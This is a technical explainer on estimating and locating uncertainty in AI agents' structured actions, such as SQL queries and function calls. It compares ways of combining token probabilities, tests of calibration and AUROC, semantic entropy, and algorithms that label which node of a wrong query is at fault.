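# Locating uncertainty in the structured actions of AI agents

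## Structured actions and the confidence attached to them

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can look up a record, send an email or book a ticket, for example. To take an action, the model usually writes a short piece of code that other software runs. A *structured action* is an output of this kind, written in a formal grammar for a machine to execute. Database queries and function calls are the usual examples. One part of a structured action may be wrong while the rest is right, so researchers who study uncertainty in these actions want to know both how likely the whole action is to be correct and which part is most likely to be wrong.

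Some mistakes do far more harm than others. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A user who asks how many grand slams Serena Williams has won may get the count for Venus Williams, and is only misinformed. A user who asks an agent to remove a file named slash.txt may lose everything on the disk if the agent issues the command `rm -rf /`. In both cases the agent picked a sensible function but put the wrong value into it.

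### A query and a function call, drawn as trees

*Semantic parsing* is the translation of a sentence into a program that a machine can execute. When the program is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, researchers call the task *text-to-SQL*. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, give an example from Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset. A user wants the numbers of all flights coming from Los Angeles, and the right query is:

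```
SELECT flno FROM flight WHERE origin = "Los Angeles"
```

A *syntax tree* is the same program drawn as a tree, whose nodes are its clauses, operators, names and values:

```
query
├── SELECT
│   └── column: flno
├── FROM
│   └── table: flight
└── WHERE
    └── operator: =
        ├── column: origin
        └── value: "Los Angeles"
```

If the model had written `destination` instead of `origin`, and the table had a `destination` column, the query would still run. Eight of the nine nodes would be right, but the answer would be useless. Each node in the tree can have its own number attached, and *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (Hasson and Guo, 2025) estimates a separate probability of error for every node.

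A function call has a simpler shape. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a schema that lists its arguments and the type of value each one accepts. An *argument* is a named slot of the call together with the value in it. When a request needs a function, the model answers with the function's name and a set of arguments. The developer's application then runs the call and passes back the result. Suppose a user says "Book me a flight to Sydney on Friday", and the agent proposes:

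```
book_flight(from="Melbourne", to="Sydney", date="2027-03-26")

call
├── function: book_flight
├── argument: from
│   └── value: "Melbourne"
├── argument: to
│   └── value: "Sydney"
└── argument: date
    └── value: "2027-03-26"
```

Software can check the form of such a call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema, and recommends that developers always switch it on. But `from="Melbourne"` conforms to the schema whether the user lives in Melbourne or in Perth. Hasson and Guo make the same distinction for SQL, between syntactic errors, which stop a query from running, and semantic errors, which leave a query that runs but doesn't match the meaning of the question. Syntactic errors are the easier problem, because they are now fairly rare and mostly harmless. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight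 open models and found that on average 3.4% of the outputs in their largest set of answerable requests would not parse. They excluded these outputs from their analysis, reasoning that a call that cannot run cannot do any damage.

### Where token probabilities come from

A language model writes a query or a call as it writes any other text, one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Teaching slides from Stanford University break the process into two steps. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and the software then draws one token from that distribution. (It can instead take the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.) The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the two steps repeat.

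The *token probability* is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, based on all the text before it. After the text `book_flight(from="`, a model might give 0.60 to `Melbourne`, 0.25 to `Brisbane` and the rest to other cities. If it writes `Melbourne`, that token's probability is 0.60. Developers usually see the logarithm of this number, the *logprob*, which is 0 for a probability of 1 and about −0.51 for a probability of 0.60. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* describes a setting that returns the logprob of every output token, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. However, Ye and colleagues could not include the models at the top of the function-calling rankings, partly because those models' providers tend not to disclose token probabilities.

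Tokens do not map one-to-one onto the nodes of a syntax tree. One model that Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tested splits the SQL word `SELECT` into three tokens, so their three probabilities must be combined to give the model's confidence in that word. The same problem arises for a long city name and for the entire action. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) starts from the product of all the token probabilities, which is the probability of the whole text. Token scores can also be combined into one score for the whole action in several other ways.

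The grammar of a function call also inflates the average token probability. Once a model has written `book_flight(`, it has almost no choice about the argument names, quotation marks and commas, and it gives nearly all of these a probability close to 1. Ye and colleagues measured an average token probability of 0.97 on function calls, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered ordinary factual questions. The remaining uncertainty was concentrated in a few tokens, so a call can average 0.97 even when the model is very unsure of one of the values in it.

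The probability a model assigns to a token also differs from the chance that the value is right, which depends on what the user wants. A model can give `Melbourne` a probability of 0.95 because Melbourne to Sydney is a busy route, even though the user is in Brisbane. Researchers have several standard ways to test whether the two numbers agree.

### Testing a confidence score

Researchers can attach confidence to an action at two levels. *Whole-action confidence* is one number for the chance that the entire action is correct. *Part-level confidence* is a separate number for each argument, clause or node. The same tests apply to both.

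Every test needs a way to judge which outputs are correct, and simple methods can misjudge them. If the reference query contains `x > 0 AND x < 5` and the model writes the two conditions in the opposite order, a text comparison marks the model's query wrong even though it means the same thing. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, who give this example, note that running both queries and comparing the results can instead accept a wrong query, because if the reference query returns nothing, any other query that returns nothing will pass. For function calls, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used benchmark, introduced a comparison of syntax trees, which Ye and colleagues adopted.

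Now take twenty invented function calls. A scoring method reports a confidence of 0.9 for ten of them and 0.7 for the other ten.

| Reported confidence | Calls | Correct calls | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All | 20 | 14 | 70% |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the output is right. In the notation of Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a score is calibrated if

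Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. The method in the table passes at 0.9, where nine calls in ten are correct. It fails at 0.7, where only half are, so it is overconfident there.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes this in a single number. The researcher sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs. Here the gaps are 0 and 0.2 and each bin holds half of the calls, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Real scores spread over many values, so the result depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which of two methods appears better calibrated.

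Calibration also varies a good deal from task to task, so good calibration on one kind of structured action doesn't guarantee it on another. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme measured a small model's token-level ECE at about 0.013 on requests to a digital assistant and 0.076 on the SQL queries of Spider. The assistant data had many more training examples, but when they cut it down to the size of Spider, the error rose only to 0.024.

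*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Of the twenty calls, 14 are correct and 6 are wrong, which makes 84 pairs of one correct and one wrong call. The correct call has the higher score in 45 pairs and the lower score in 5, and the scores tie in the other 34. The AUROC is therefore (45 + 17) / 84, or about 0.74, which is close to the results of the best methods that Ye and colleagues tested on function calls, mostly between 0.7 and 0.8.

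AUROC depends only on how calls are ranked by confidence, so it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose an engineer corrects the overconfidence in the table by relabelling every 0.7 as 0.5. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0, but the AUROC stays at 0.74. The confidence values now match the observed accuracy, but the method is no better at telling good calls from bad ones.

*Coverage* and *risk* describe what happens when an agent acts on its confidence scores. The agent executes an action if its confidence reaches some threshold. Otherwise it *refuses*, or abstains, which means it executes no part of the action. Coverage is the share of requests that it executes, and risk is the share of executed actions that are wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent in the example executes ten of twenty calls and gets one wrong, for a coverage of 50% and a risk of 10%. If it executes everything, coverage is 100%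 and risk is 30%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a standard formal treatment and plots risk against coverage for every threshold to show the full trade-off. Somov and Tutubalina instead use "coverage" for the share of wrong queries that a system catches.

Ye and colleagues studied requests that required several calls and a choice among several functions. Refusing the 30% of requests with the most uncertain scores raised accuracy on the rest from 79% to 86%, though about one in seven of the executed requests was still wrong.

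### Calibrated and useless

A second method reports a confidence of 0.7 for all twenty calls. Since 70% of the calls are correct, the method is perfectly calibrated, and its ECE of 0 is better than the 0.10 of the method in the table. But it is nearly useless for deciding which calls to execute, because every pair of calls ties and the AUROC is 0.5. Whatever the threshold, the agent can only execute all of the calls, at a risk of 30%, or none.

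Subramani and colleagues use this example to argue that calibration error should never be the only target. The problem is general, since Lin and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the average accuracy is always calibrated. It matters even more for part-level confidence. A method that gave every argument of every call a score equal to the average argument accuracy would have an ECE of 0 but could never single out a doubtful argument.

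### The flight to Sydney

In the earlier example, the user wants a flight to Sydney on Friday. Suppose the chance of being right is 0.60 for `from="Melbourne"`, 0.98 for `to="Sydney"` and 0.97 for `date="2027-03-26"`. These numbers are invented, but they reflect a familiar situation. The user named the destination and the day, so only small doubts remain about them (there is a Sydney in Nova Scotia, and "Friday" might mean the Friday after next). The departure city is less certain because the model supplied it without the user naming one.

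If `book_flight` is the right function, the whole call is correct only when all three values are. Its chance of being correct is therefore at most 0.60 and, because the three chances of error add up to 0.45, at least 0.55. If the errors are independent, it is about 0.57. But a call whose three arguments each had a 0.83 chance of being correct would also be at about 0.57. Even the best possible whole-action score would be nearly the same for both calls, although they need different treatment. The first has one especially uncertain argument, which the user could settle with one answer, while all three arguments in the second are uncertain.

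Two questions remain. The first is how an agent can tell that `from` is the doubtful argument. It isn't given the 0.60, so it has to rely on token probabilities, other drafts of the same call, or a comparison between the call and what the user said. The second is whether it should then ask the user which city they are leaving from or refuse the call. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme observe that holding back or asking makes sense when confidence is low, but that an agent that does so when confidence is high may annoy people until they stop using it.

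## Combining token scores into one score for the whole action

A language model gives each token a probability, but an agent deciding whether to run a call needs a single score for the whole call. The usual methods are to multiply the token probabilities, average them, or keep only the lowest. Researchers have tried all three on database queries and function calls, and the results differ more than expected from such simple arithmetic.

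### Product, mean and minimum

Suppose the agent in the earlier Sydney flight example somehow has scores of 0.60 for the departure city, 0.98 for the destination and 0.97 for the date.

| Combination | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Mean | (0.60 + 0.98 + 0.97) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | the lowest of the three | 0.60 |

The product has the clearest meaning. Each token's probability already takes the earlier text into account, so multiplying all the token probabilities gives the exact probability that the model would write this text. That step needs no assumption of independence. The assumptions come in when someone reads the result as the chance that the call is correct. For that to work, the token probabilities must match the real chances of being right, and there must be only one way to write the correct call. Often there are several. A call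 that lists `to` before `from` books the same flight, and whatever probability the model gives to that version is missing from the product. (Multiplying separate scores for whole arguments, as in the table, does assume that their errors are independent.)

Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Ye and colleagues use the sum of the negative logarithms, which for the flight is 0.51 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.56. A higher sum means more uncertainty, and using the sum ranks calls by uncertainty in the same order as using the product.

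The minimum scores a call by its weakest part and ignores the rest. A call with three arguments at 0.60 would also score 0.60, even though the chance that all three are right would be only 0.22 if their errors were independent. The mean lets strong parts make up for a weak one, but a wrong departure city ruins the booking however sure the agent is of the date. The mean for this call is 0.85, although its chance of being correct can be no higher than 0.60.

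### The effect of length

Each extra token multiplies the product of token probabilities by a number no greater than 1. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.97, the product is 0.54 for a 20-token query and 0.30 for a 40-token query. Part of this drop is justified, because a longer query has more places where the model can make an error. The rest occurs because a longer query also has more harmless choices, such as which of two equivalent keywords to write.

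A common remedy is to take the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* token scores. *MARS* (2024) gives the formula and notes that the result no longer corresponds to a probability distribution. The geometric mean of the three flight scores is 0.83, close to their ordinary mean. It also shares the ordinary mean's weakness that one low score among many high ones barely changes it. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that correcting for length can introduce a new bias.

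The ordinary mean tends to rise with length when the extra tokens are easy to predict. Suppose the flight call contains 17 more tokens for the function name, the argument names and the punctuation, each with probability 1. The product stays at 0.57 and the minimum at 0.60, but the mean rises from 0.85 to 0.98.

Length can also distort the tests of these scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that AUROC rankings become skewed when the confidence score and the measure of correctness share a bias, such as a preference for short answers. They also found this effect in experiments with seven common measures of correctness. A careful study therefore includes a dummy score that only counts tokens, to show how well length alone predicts correctness.

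### Early results from dialogue and SQL

In 2022, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme ran an early large study of calibration in semantic parsing. They used two datasets of requests to a digital assistant, SMCalFlow and TreeDST, and two of database questions, Spider and CoSQL. They trained the same models on both kinds of task, mainly versions of T5 and BART with at most 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

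The models' confidence in each token was fairly close to their accuracy on the assistant requests, but they were badly overconfident on SQL. The smaller amount of SQL training data explained little of this difference. Accuracy and confidence both fell on unusual assistant requests. On the SQL dataset Spider, accuracy fell slightly as the questions became more unusual, but confidence rose. The models apparently hadn't learned to recognize unfamiliar database questions. T5-large's calibration error was about twice as high on the hardest class of Spider queries as on the easiest.

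Some of the overconfidence came from marking the queries by text comparison. For one model, T5-base, running the queries and comparing the results instead reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

They then needed one score for each program, so they compared the minimum and the mean of its token scores on SMCalFlow. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

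| Model | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| T5-large | 0.083 | 0.180 |
| MISO | 0.056 | 0.055 |

For BART and T5, the mean more than doubled the error. The paper's explanation is that a single doubtful decision gets "washed out" by the many tokens that are easy to predict, such as the `SELECT` at the start of most queries. MISO shows no such gap. It predicts the nodes of the program's graph instead of writing out its text, so it probably has much less easy punctuation to dilute the average.

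The paper used the minimum from then on, but it did not test the product, and this comparison covered only one dataset of assistant requests.

### Which combination works for SQL

Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, added the product to the comparison. They tested it on Spider and on BIRD, a dataset with longer and harder queries. With token probabilities from the 8-billion-parameter version of the Llama model, the AUROC values were:

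| Combination | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.785 | 0.746 |
| Minimum | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| Mean | 0.620 | 0.717 |
| Geometric mean | 0.620 | 0.697 |

The product also came first among these four with each of the three other models used for scoring. The minimum beat the mean on Spider, in line with the 2022 result, but on BIRD the mean beat the minimum with three of the four models.

The same study also asked a model whether a finished query was correct and used the probability of the answer "correct" as the score. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this was no better than guessing on Spider, at 0.489. With the 70-billion-parameter version, it reached 0.804 on Spider, slightly above the product, and 0.796 on BIRD, clearly above it. Larger models may therefore be better at judging a query than their token probabilities suggest.

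*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compared the product and the mean on the same two datasets with four other models. For all four, the product had the higher AUROC on Spider and the mean had the higher AUROC on BIRD. With GPT-4o-mini, the product scored 0.77 and the mean 0.68 on Spider, while the product scored 0.72 and the mean 0.75 on BIRD. The paper's explanation is query length. More than 80% of the BIRD queries grouped by length had at least 26 tokens, while about half of the Spider queries had 15 or fewer.

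This result agrees with Ramachandran and Sarawagi's on Spider but contradicts theirs on BIRD. The two studies used different models, so it is hard to tell which result would apply to a new system. The product seems better for short queries, but the evidence for long ones is mixed.

Entezari Maleki and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing which tokens count. Their SQL-aware score leaves out tokens that cannot affect the result, such as extra spaces, redundant parentheses and the optional keyword `INNER` in `INNER JOIN`. Where it is safe, the score also merges the probabilities of equivalent forms, such as `select` and `SELECT`, or `x=y` and `y=x`. With GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, this raised the AUROC of the mean from 0.75 to 0.83 and cut its calibration error from 0.19 to 0.10. On Spider, it raised the AUROC of the product from 0.77 to 0.80. They also removed the features one at a time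 from the version for GPT-3.5 on BIRD, and found that excluding irrelevant tokens helped most, followed by merging upper and lower case. The other kinds of merging made little difference.

Developers who can't see token probabilities have weaker options. Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 gave AUROC values of only 0.55 to 0.58 across the two datasets, and on BIRD the calibration error was above 0.5 for every model. A better method was to have the model write several queries, run them all and count how many returned the same result. This gave 0.63 to 0.72 on Spider and 0.66 to 0.76 on BIRD, but it requires writing and running the extra queries.

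No single method works best for other kinds of agent action either. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) uses these scores to choose among several proposed actions. The mean worked best for command-line tasks and a simulated household, and the minimum worked best for a shopping task in which the agent had to get a series of steps right. These results come from a single run on development data, so small differences between them are weak evidence. When an agent takes many actions, the same choice arises again in combining scores across actions. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) compares scores that first combine the tokens of each action and then take either the mean or the minimum over the actions.

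### Measuring the weakest token by its entropy

Somov and Tutubalina also judge a query by its weakest token, but they measure weakness by *entropy*. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ p log p

and it is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The score for a query is the highest entropy at any of its token positions.

Entropy can distinguish between cases that have the same minimum probability. Suppose a model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.60 and a single rival 0.40. The entropy is 0.67. If the remaining 0.40 is instead spread evenly over forty rivals, the entropy rises to 2.15, although the chosen token's probability is still 0.60. Calculating entropy requires the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which OpenAI's service does not return, so the paper's GPT-4 system used the average log-probability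 instead.

The scores were tested on four difficult test sets. Three came from a cleaned-up version of Spider, with databases, query patterns or query lengths that were not in the models' training data. The fourth, EHRSQL, consists of questions about hospital records, including some that the database cannot answer. A simple statistical model then classified each query as probably right or probably wrong using only its score.

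The method caught about 80% of the wrong queries on average, but 36% of the queries it rejected were correct. After the rejections, users got only one or two correct queries for every five requests. The method did much better on the hospital data, where for some models only about 10% of the rejected queries were correct. The score detected queries written for unanswerable questions more often than wrong queries for answerable ones. This limits the score's value for an agent, whose typical error is a plausible call with one wrong value.

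The raw entropy score was poorly calibrated, but standard rescaling methods improved its calibration for every model. Longer wrong queries were expected to get lower confidence, but there was no clear relationship between their length and confidence. One likely reason is that a weakest-token score, unlike a product of token scores, does not automatically fall as a query gets longer.

### Eight models on function calls

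Ye and colleagues made the most thorough comparison for function calls, testing eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on the Berkeley function-calling tasks. In 400 of the requests, the model had one function available and needed to call it once. The other 600 required a choice among several functions, several calls, or both. They scored each task separately and then pooled all 1,000 requests. The pooled test is more realistic because a working agent would normally apply one threshold to every request.

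They compared the scores described above with *semantic entropy*, a leading method for ordinary question answering. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several drafts of its answer, ten in this study, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Software groups together the drafts that mean the same thing.
3. The score is the entropy of the groups. It is 0 if all the drafts agree, and it grows as they spread over more groups.

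If six of ten drafts of the flight call left from Melbourne, three from Brisbane and one from Perth, the entropy would be 0.90. (This simple version counts drafts. The main version weights each group by the probabilities of the drafts in it.)

The table shows the AUROC on all 1,000 requests, averaged over the eight models.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities (ranks like the product) | 0.76 |
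| Least likely token (minimum) | 0.72 |
| Average log-probability (ranks like the geometric mean) | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping identical texts | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping by syntax tree | 0.74 |
| Asking the model whether the call is right | 0.68 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 |

Length alone does better than guessing here, probably because requests that need several calls are both longer and harder. On the 400 simplest requests, length alone scored only 0.56, while the summed log-probability scored 0.77, so length cannot explain most of the summed log-probability's success.

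The way software groups the drafts matters a good deal. The original version of semantic entropy uses a language model to judge whether two texts imply each other. In a test on function calls with one model, this reached an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.75 for grouping only identical texts. Grouping by syntax tree, which treats two calls as the same if they pass the same values to the same function in any order, raised the average AUROC on eight of the ten sets of requests.

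The summed log-probability is only slightly better than the best version of semantic entropy. In a paired comparison across models, it did better on all ten sets of requests, but the difference was statistically significant only on the two that included impossible requests, where none of the available functions could do what the user asked. Semantic entropy caught up on the answerable requests when the drafts were sampled with more randomness, or when thirty were sampled instead of ten. It was also slightly better than the summed log-probability at picking out errors among the 30% of calls with the most uncertain scores. The authors conclude that semantic entropy has no clear advantage. It also multiplies the computation needed to write each call by the number of drafts, which is a good reason to start with the summed log-probability.

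### Why extra drafts add little

The models assigned high probability to most tokens in a function call (0.97 on average), so their drafts of the same call tended to be nearly identical. Ten drafts fell into an average of 3.4 groups for function calls, compared with 6.4 for factual questions.

In one wrong call from the study, the user had asked, among other things, for the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. The function accepts only a sculpture and an artist, but the model added a third argument, `year=1882`. The model was slightly uncertain about the word `year`, but the alternative was much less likely, so every draft included the mistake. The drafts differed only in details that didn't affect the meaning, such as the type of quotation mark. Semantic entropy therefore could not detect this uncertainty, while the lower probability of `year` still counted in the sum.

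If a model gives a token a probability of 0.90, there is about a 35% chance that ten drafts will all contain that token, in which case comparing them won't reveal the model's uncertainty. The token probability reveals it from a single draft.

The commercial models behind many working agents seem to produce identical drafts even more often, which makes agreement between drafts less informative. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) sampled each call five times from two sizes of a widely used closed model and found that 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical. Agreement between drafts had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 for these models, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for a family of open models whose drafts varied more.

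Token probabilities also tend to be unavailable for closed models, which rules out the scores that take the least compute. Zhao and colleagues instead use a second, smaller open model. They give it the same conversation and the proposed call, and measure the probability it assigns to each argument value. Some values are likely whatever the user asks for, so their best version subtracts the log-probability of the same value when the user's request is hidden. If `Melbourne` is just as probable without the request as with it, the request doesn't support that value. For the two closed models, these scores reached 0.72 to 0.77, about the same as the best scores in the study of open models, and each call needed only one pass through the small model.

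### Counting only the tokens that carry a decision

Much of a function call is fixed by its grammar, so Ye and colleagues also tried leaving those tokens out. They kept the tokens where the model makes a choice that could be wrong:

- whether to call a function at all, and which one
- which arguments to include, and with what values
- whether to add another argument or another call

They dropped tokens such as equals signs, and the rest of a function's name once its first token identified the function. They chose which tokens to keep using simple rules based on the form of the call, without access to the right answer. For one model, they kept 54% of the tokens. Subramani and colleagues use a simpler rule for their product score, leaving out the labels that appear in every output and any text after the arguments.

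The selection raised the average AUROC of the summed log-probability from 0.76 to 0.78, but this gain is not statistically significant. In a model-by-model comparison, the typical difference between the two scores was tiny, and which score did better depended on the set of requests. Eight models are too few to detect a small effect, so selection may still improve ranking, though probably only modestly.

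The effect on calibration was clearer. The authors measured it with a smoothed form of expected calibration error that does not depend on bins:

| Score | All tokens | Decision tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.147 | 0.091 |
| Minimum | 0.075 | 0.053 |

Keeping only the tokens that carry a decision improved the calibration of the product on nine of the ten sets of requests and of the minimum on six. The product was underconfident, meaning that it was lower than the share of calls that were right, and dropping the other tokens raises the product by removing some of the needless multiplication. The average was the worst calibrated. It was around 0.97 for models that were right less than 90% of the time, and selecting tokens hardly helped.

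The product ranked the calls best, but the minimum was better calibrated. Ranking matters more for an agent that must decide which calls to run, because calibration is easier to repair afterwards, either by rescaling the score against past results or by using how often each clause recurs across drafts. However, rescaling that keeps the calls in the same order cannot calibrate every score. It could not calibrate the confidence that models stated when Ye and colleagues asked them whether a call was right, because accuracy rose, fell, rose again and fell again as that confidence increased.

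All these results come from single requests to small and medium-sized open models, with the available functions listed in the prompt. The authors expect the advantage of the summed log-probability to carry over to other settings, because it follows from the rigid format of function calls. They did not test conversations in which an early mistake affects later calls.

### Different calls with the same score

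The flight call has the same product as a call with three scores of 0.83, although most of its doubt lies in one argument. A third call shows that the minimum and the mean have blind spots too:

| Argument scores | Product | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The minimum gives the flight call the same score as a call in which every argument scores near 0.5. The mean ranks the flight call first, slightly above the call with three scores of 0.83.

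An agent could keep both the product and the minimum, which together would tell these three calls apart, but it would still have no record of which argument was responsible for a low score. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest this information is worth keeping. They used a set of function calls in which the usual error was a wrong argument value. When they asked the second model to judge each call as a whole, the AUROC was about 0.55 for two of the agents they checked. The probabilities of the argument values, adjusted for how likely each value was without the request, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79.

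The simplest way to find the doubtful part of an action, picking the token with the lowest probability, can select the wrong place. In the call with `year=1882`, for example, one of the few uncertain tokens only determined which of two kinds of quotation mark was used.

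## Deciding which part of a wrong query is wrong

We can say that the quotation mark in the `year=1882` call was the wrong place to look only if we know the right place. Comparing the result of a model's query with the result of the reference query, which a person wrote as the correct answer, doesn't show whether a particular column name in the model's query is right. To train or test a method that locates errors, researchers need a rule that compares the queries themselves and labels each node of the model's query right or wrong.

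Four small pairs, adapted from examples by Hasson and Guo, show what such a rule has to handle:

| The model's query | The reference query | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT SUM(wage) FROM employee` | `SELECT SUM(salary) FROM employee` | The column, but not the `SUM` |
| `SELECT * FROM t WHERE a > b` | `SELECT * FROM t WHERE b < a` | Nothing |
| `SELECT x.name FROM artist AS x` | `SELECT a.name FROM artist AS a` | Nothing, because `x` and `a` are two nicknames for the same table |
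| `SELECT * FROM t` | `SELECT * FROM t ORDER BY a` | The missing `ORDER BY` |

A word-by-word comparison finds errors in the second and third pairs, where there are none, and has nothing to mark in the fourth.

### Blaming everything above the error

Subtree hashing compares queries as trees instead of text. Hasson and Guo describe an anonymous 2024 paper that used it to label the nodes in a model's query. The method computes a hash for each node, which is a short code derived from the node and everything below it. Different data almost always produce different hashes, so the method labels a node correct if a node in the reference query has the same hash.

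However, one wrong leaf changes the hash of every node above it. In the first pair, `SUM(wage)` and `SUM(salary)` have different hashes, so the method marks the `SUM` as wrong along with the column. If the nine-node flight query from earlier had `destination` instead of `origin`, the method would mark four nodes as wrong: the column, the `=`, the `WHERE` and the query as a whole. A classifier that learns from these labels will tend to flag the whole filter as doubtful, when the user only needs to check one column.

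### How Hasson and Guo label each node

The algorithm of Hasson and Guo tries to blame only the node that is wrong. It has four steps:

1. It labels every node in the model's query an error. It also works out which table each nickname stands for, so that `x.name` and `a.name` count as the same column.
2. It compares the two trees from the top down. If two nodes and everything below them are equivalent, it marks that part of the model's query correct. Otherwise the upper node keeps its error label, and the algorithm compares each of its children with each child of the reference node.
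3. It removes the error label from containers, such as `SELECT`, `FROM`, `WHERE` and `=`, when only their children differ.
4. It takes each node that still has an error label and searches the entire reference query for an equivalent. If it finds one, it marks the node correct.

Two nodes are equivalent if they have the same type and content, allowing for some differences in order. For example, `a = b` matches `b = a`, and `a > b` matches `b < a`.

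In the flight query, step 2 leaves error labels on `destination` and on the nodes above it, and step 3 clears the nodes above. Step 4 repairs a side effect of step 2, which compares every child with every other child and can therefore put an error label on a correct table name after comparing it with something else. At the end, only `destination` is wrong. (The paper's trees place each name in its own node below the column or table, so one wrong name can count as two errors.)

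Hasson and Guo show that the labels match intuition on 13 small pairs, five of which are labeled incorrectly without step 4. However, they used these pairs while designing the algorithm, so the pairs don't show how well it works on new queries.

Step 4 can also clear a real error. Suppose a user asks where the flights from Sydney go, and the model swaps two columns:

```
model:      SELECT origin FROM flight WHERE destination = "Sydney"
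reference:  SELECT destination FROM flight WHERE origin = "Sydney"
```

Both column names appear somewhere in the reference, so the published algorithm would label every node of the wrong query correct. The 13 pairs include no swap of this kind. The published list of containers also omits `SUM`, so the algorithm may still label the `SUM` in the first pair incorrect, which is the paper's example of a mistake that subtree hashing makes.

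The algorithm can also mark correct parts of a query as wrong, because it never runs the queries. To find the youngest student, one query might sort by age and keep the first row, while another might select the student whose age equals the minimum. Unless two students tie for youngest, both queries return the same name. But if the reference uses the minimum and the model's query sorts, the algorithm marks the model's `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT` as wrong.

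### A missing clause has no node

In the fourth pair, the model's query has no `ORDER BY` node to label as an error. Hasson and Guo therefore don't penalize omissions, so a query whose only fault is a missing clause is labeled entirely correct. They suggest that a separate completeness score could cover this case.

Queries can leave out what they need in too many ways for omissions to be treated as a rare exception. For *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had experts sort the errors in 999 wrong queries into 31 types, six of which involve a missing piece. They also tested whether language models could name the types of error in each query. GPT-4o, an older model, recognized 67% of the missing conditions that were stated outright in the question. It recognized only 19% of missing clauses, 14% of missing conditions that were only implied in the question and 12% of missing subqueries.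 A model can notice an omission by comparing the query with the question, but GPT-4o did so much less often when the missing piece was not mentioned directly in the question.

One solution is to predict the type of error before its location. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to output a special token for each type of error it detects in a query, then looks for the relevant nodes, tables and columns. An error type can describe something missing from the query, which has no node to score.

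Another solution is to label a token next to the omission as wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, defined the wrong parts of a Python program as those that a minimal repair would change. They asked stronger models to fix each failing program with as few edits as possible, kept the smallest repair that passed all the tests, and labelled the changed tokens wrong. If the repair inserted new code, they also labelled the token just after the gap wrong.

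This definition doesn't require the program to resemble one particular reference. On average, the repairs changed 39% of the tokens in GPT-4o's failing programs. When the stronger models found no repair, Gros and Devanbu compared the program with a reference solution if there was one, and this comparison marked 65% of the tokens as wrong. Those programs were probably harder to fix, so the definition explains only part of the gap between the two percentages.

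*EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na et al., 2026) uses the database to find which clause is at fault. It builds up the model's query one clause at a time, in the order in which a database logically processes them, and records how each clause changes the result. If the final result lacks rows it should contain, and adding the `WHERE` clause removed rows, the method blames the `WHERE` clause. A model trained with this clause-by-clause feedback correctly answered 71.3% of the questions in the BIRD development set, compared with 68.5% when every clause in a query received the same feedback. The blame is therefore useful for training on average, but this doesn't establish that it is right for any given query. The method can also blame only clauses that the query contains.

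Function calls make omissions easier to handle, because a missing argument still has a named slot in the schema that could carry a score.

### A classifier for single nodes

With labels from their algorithm, Hasson and Guo trained a classifier to estimate the chance that each node is wrong. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The classifier doesn't see the reference query. It sees 72 features of the node, including:

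- its type, its depth in the tree and the type of its parent
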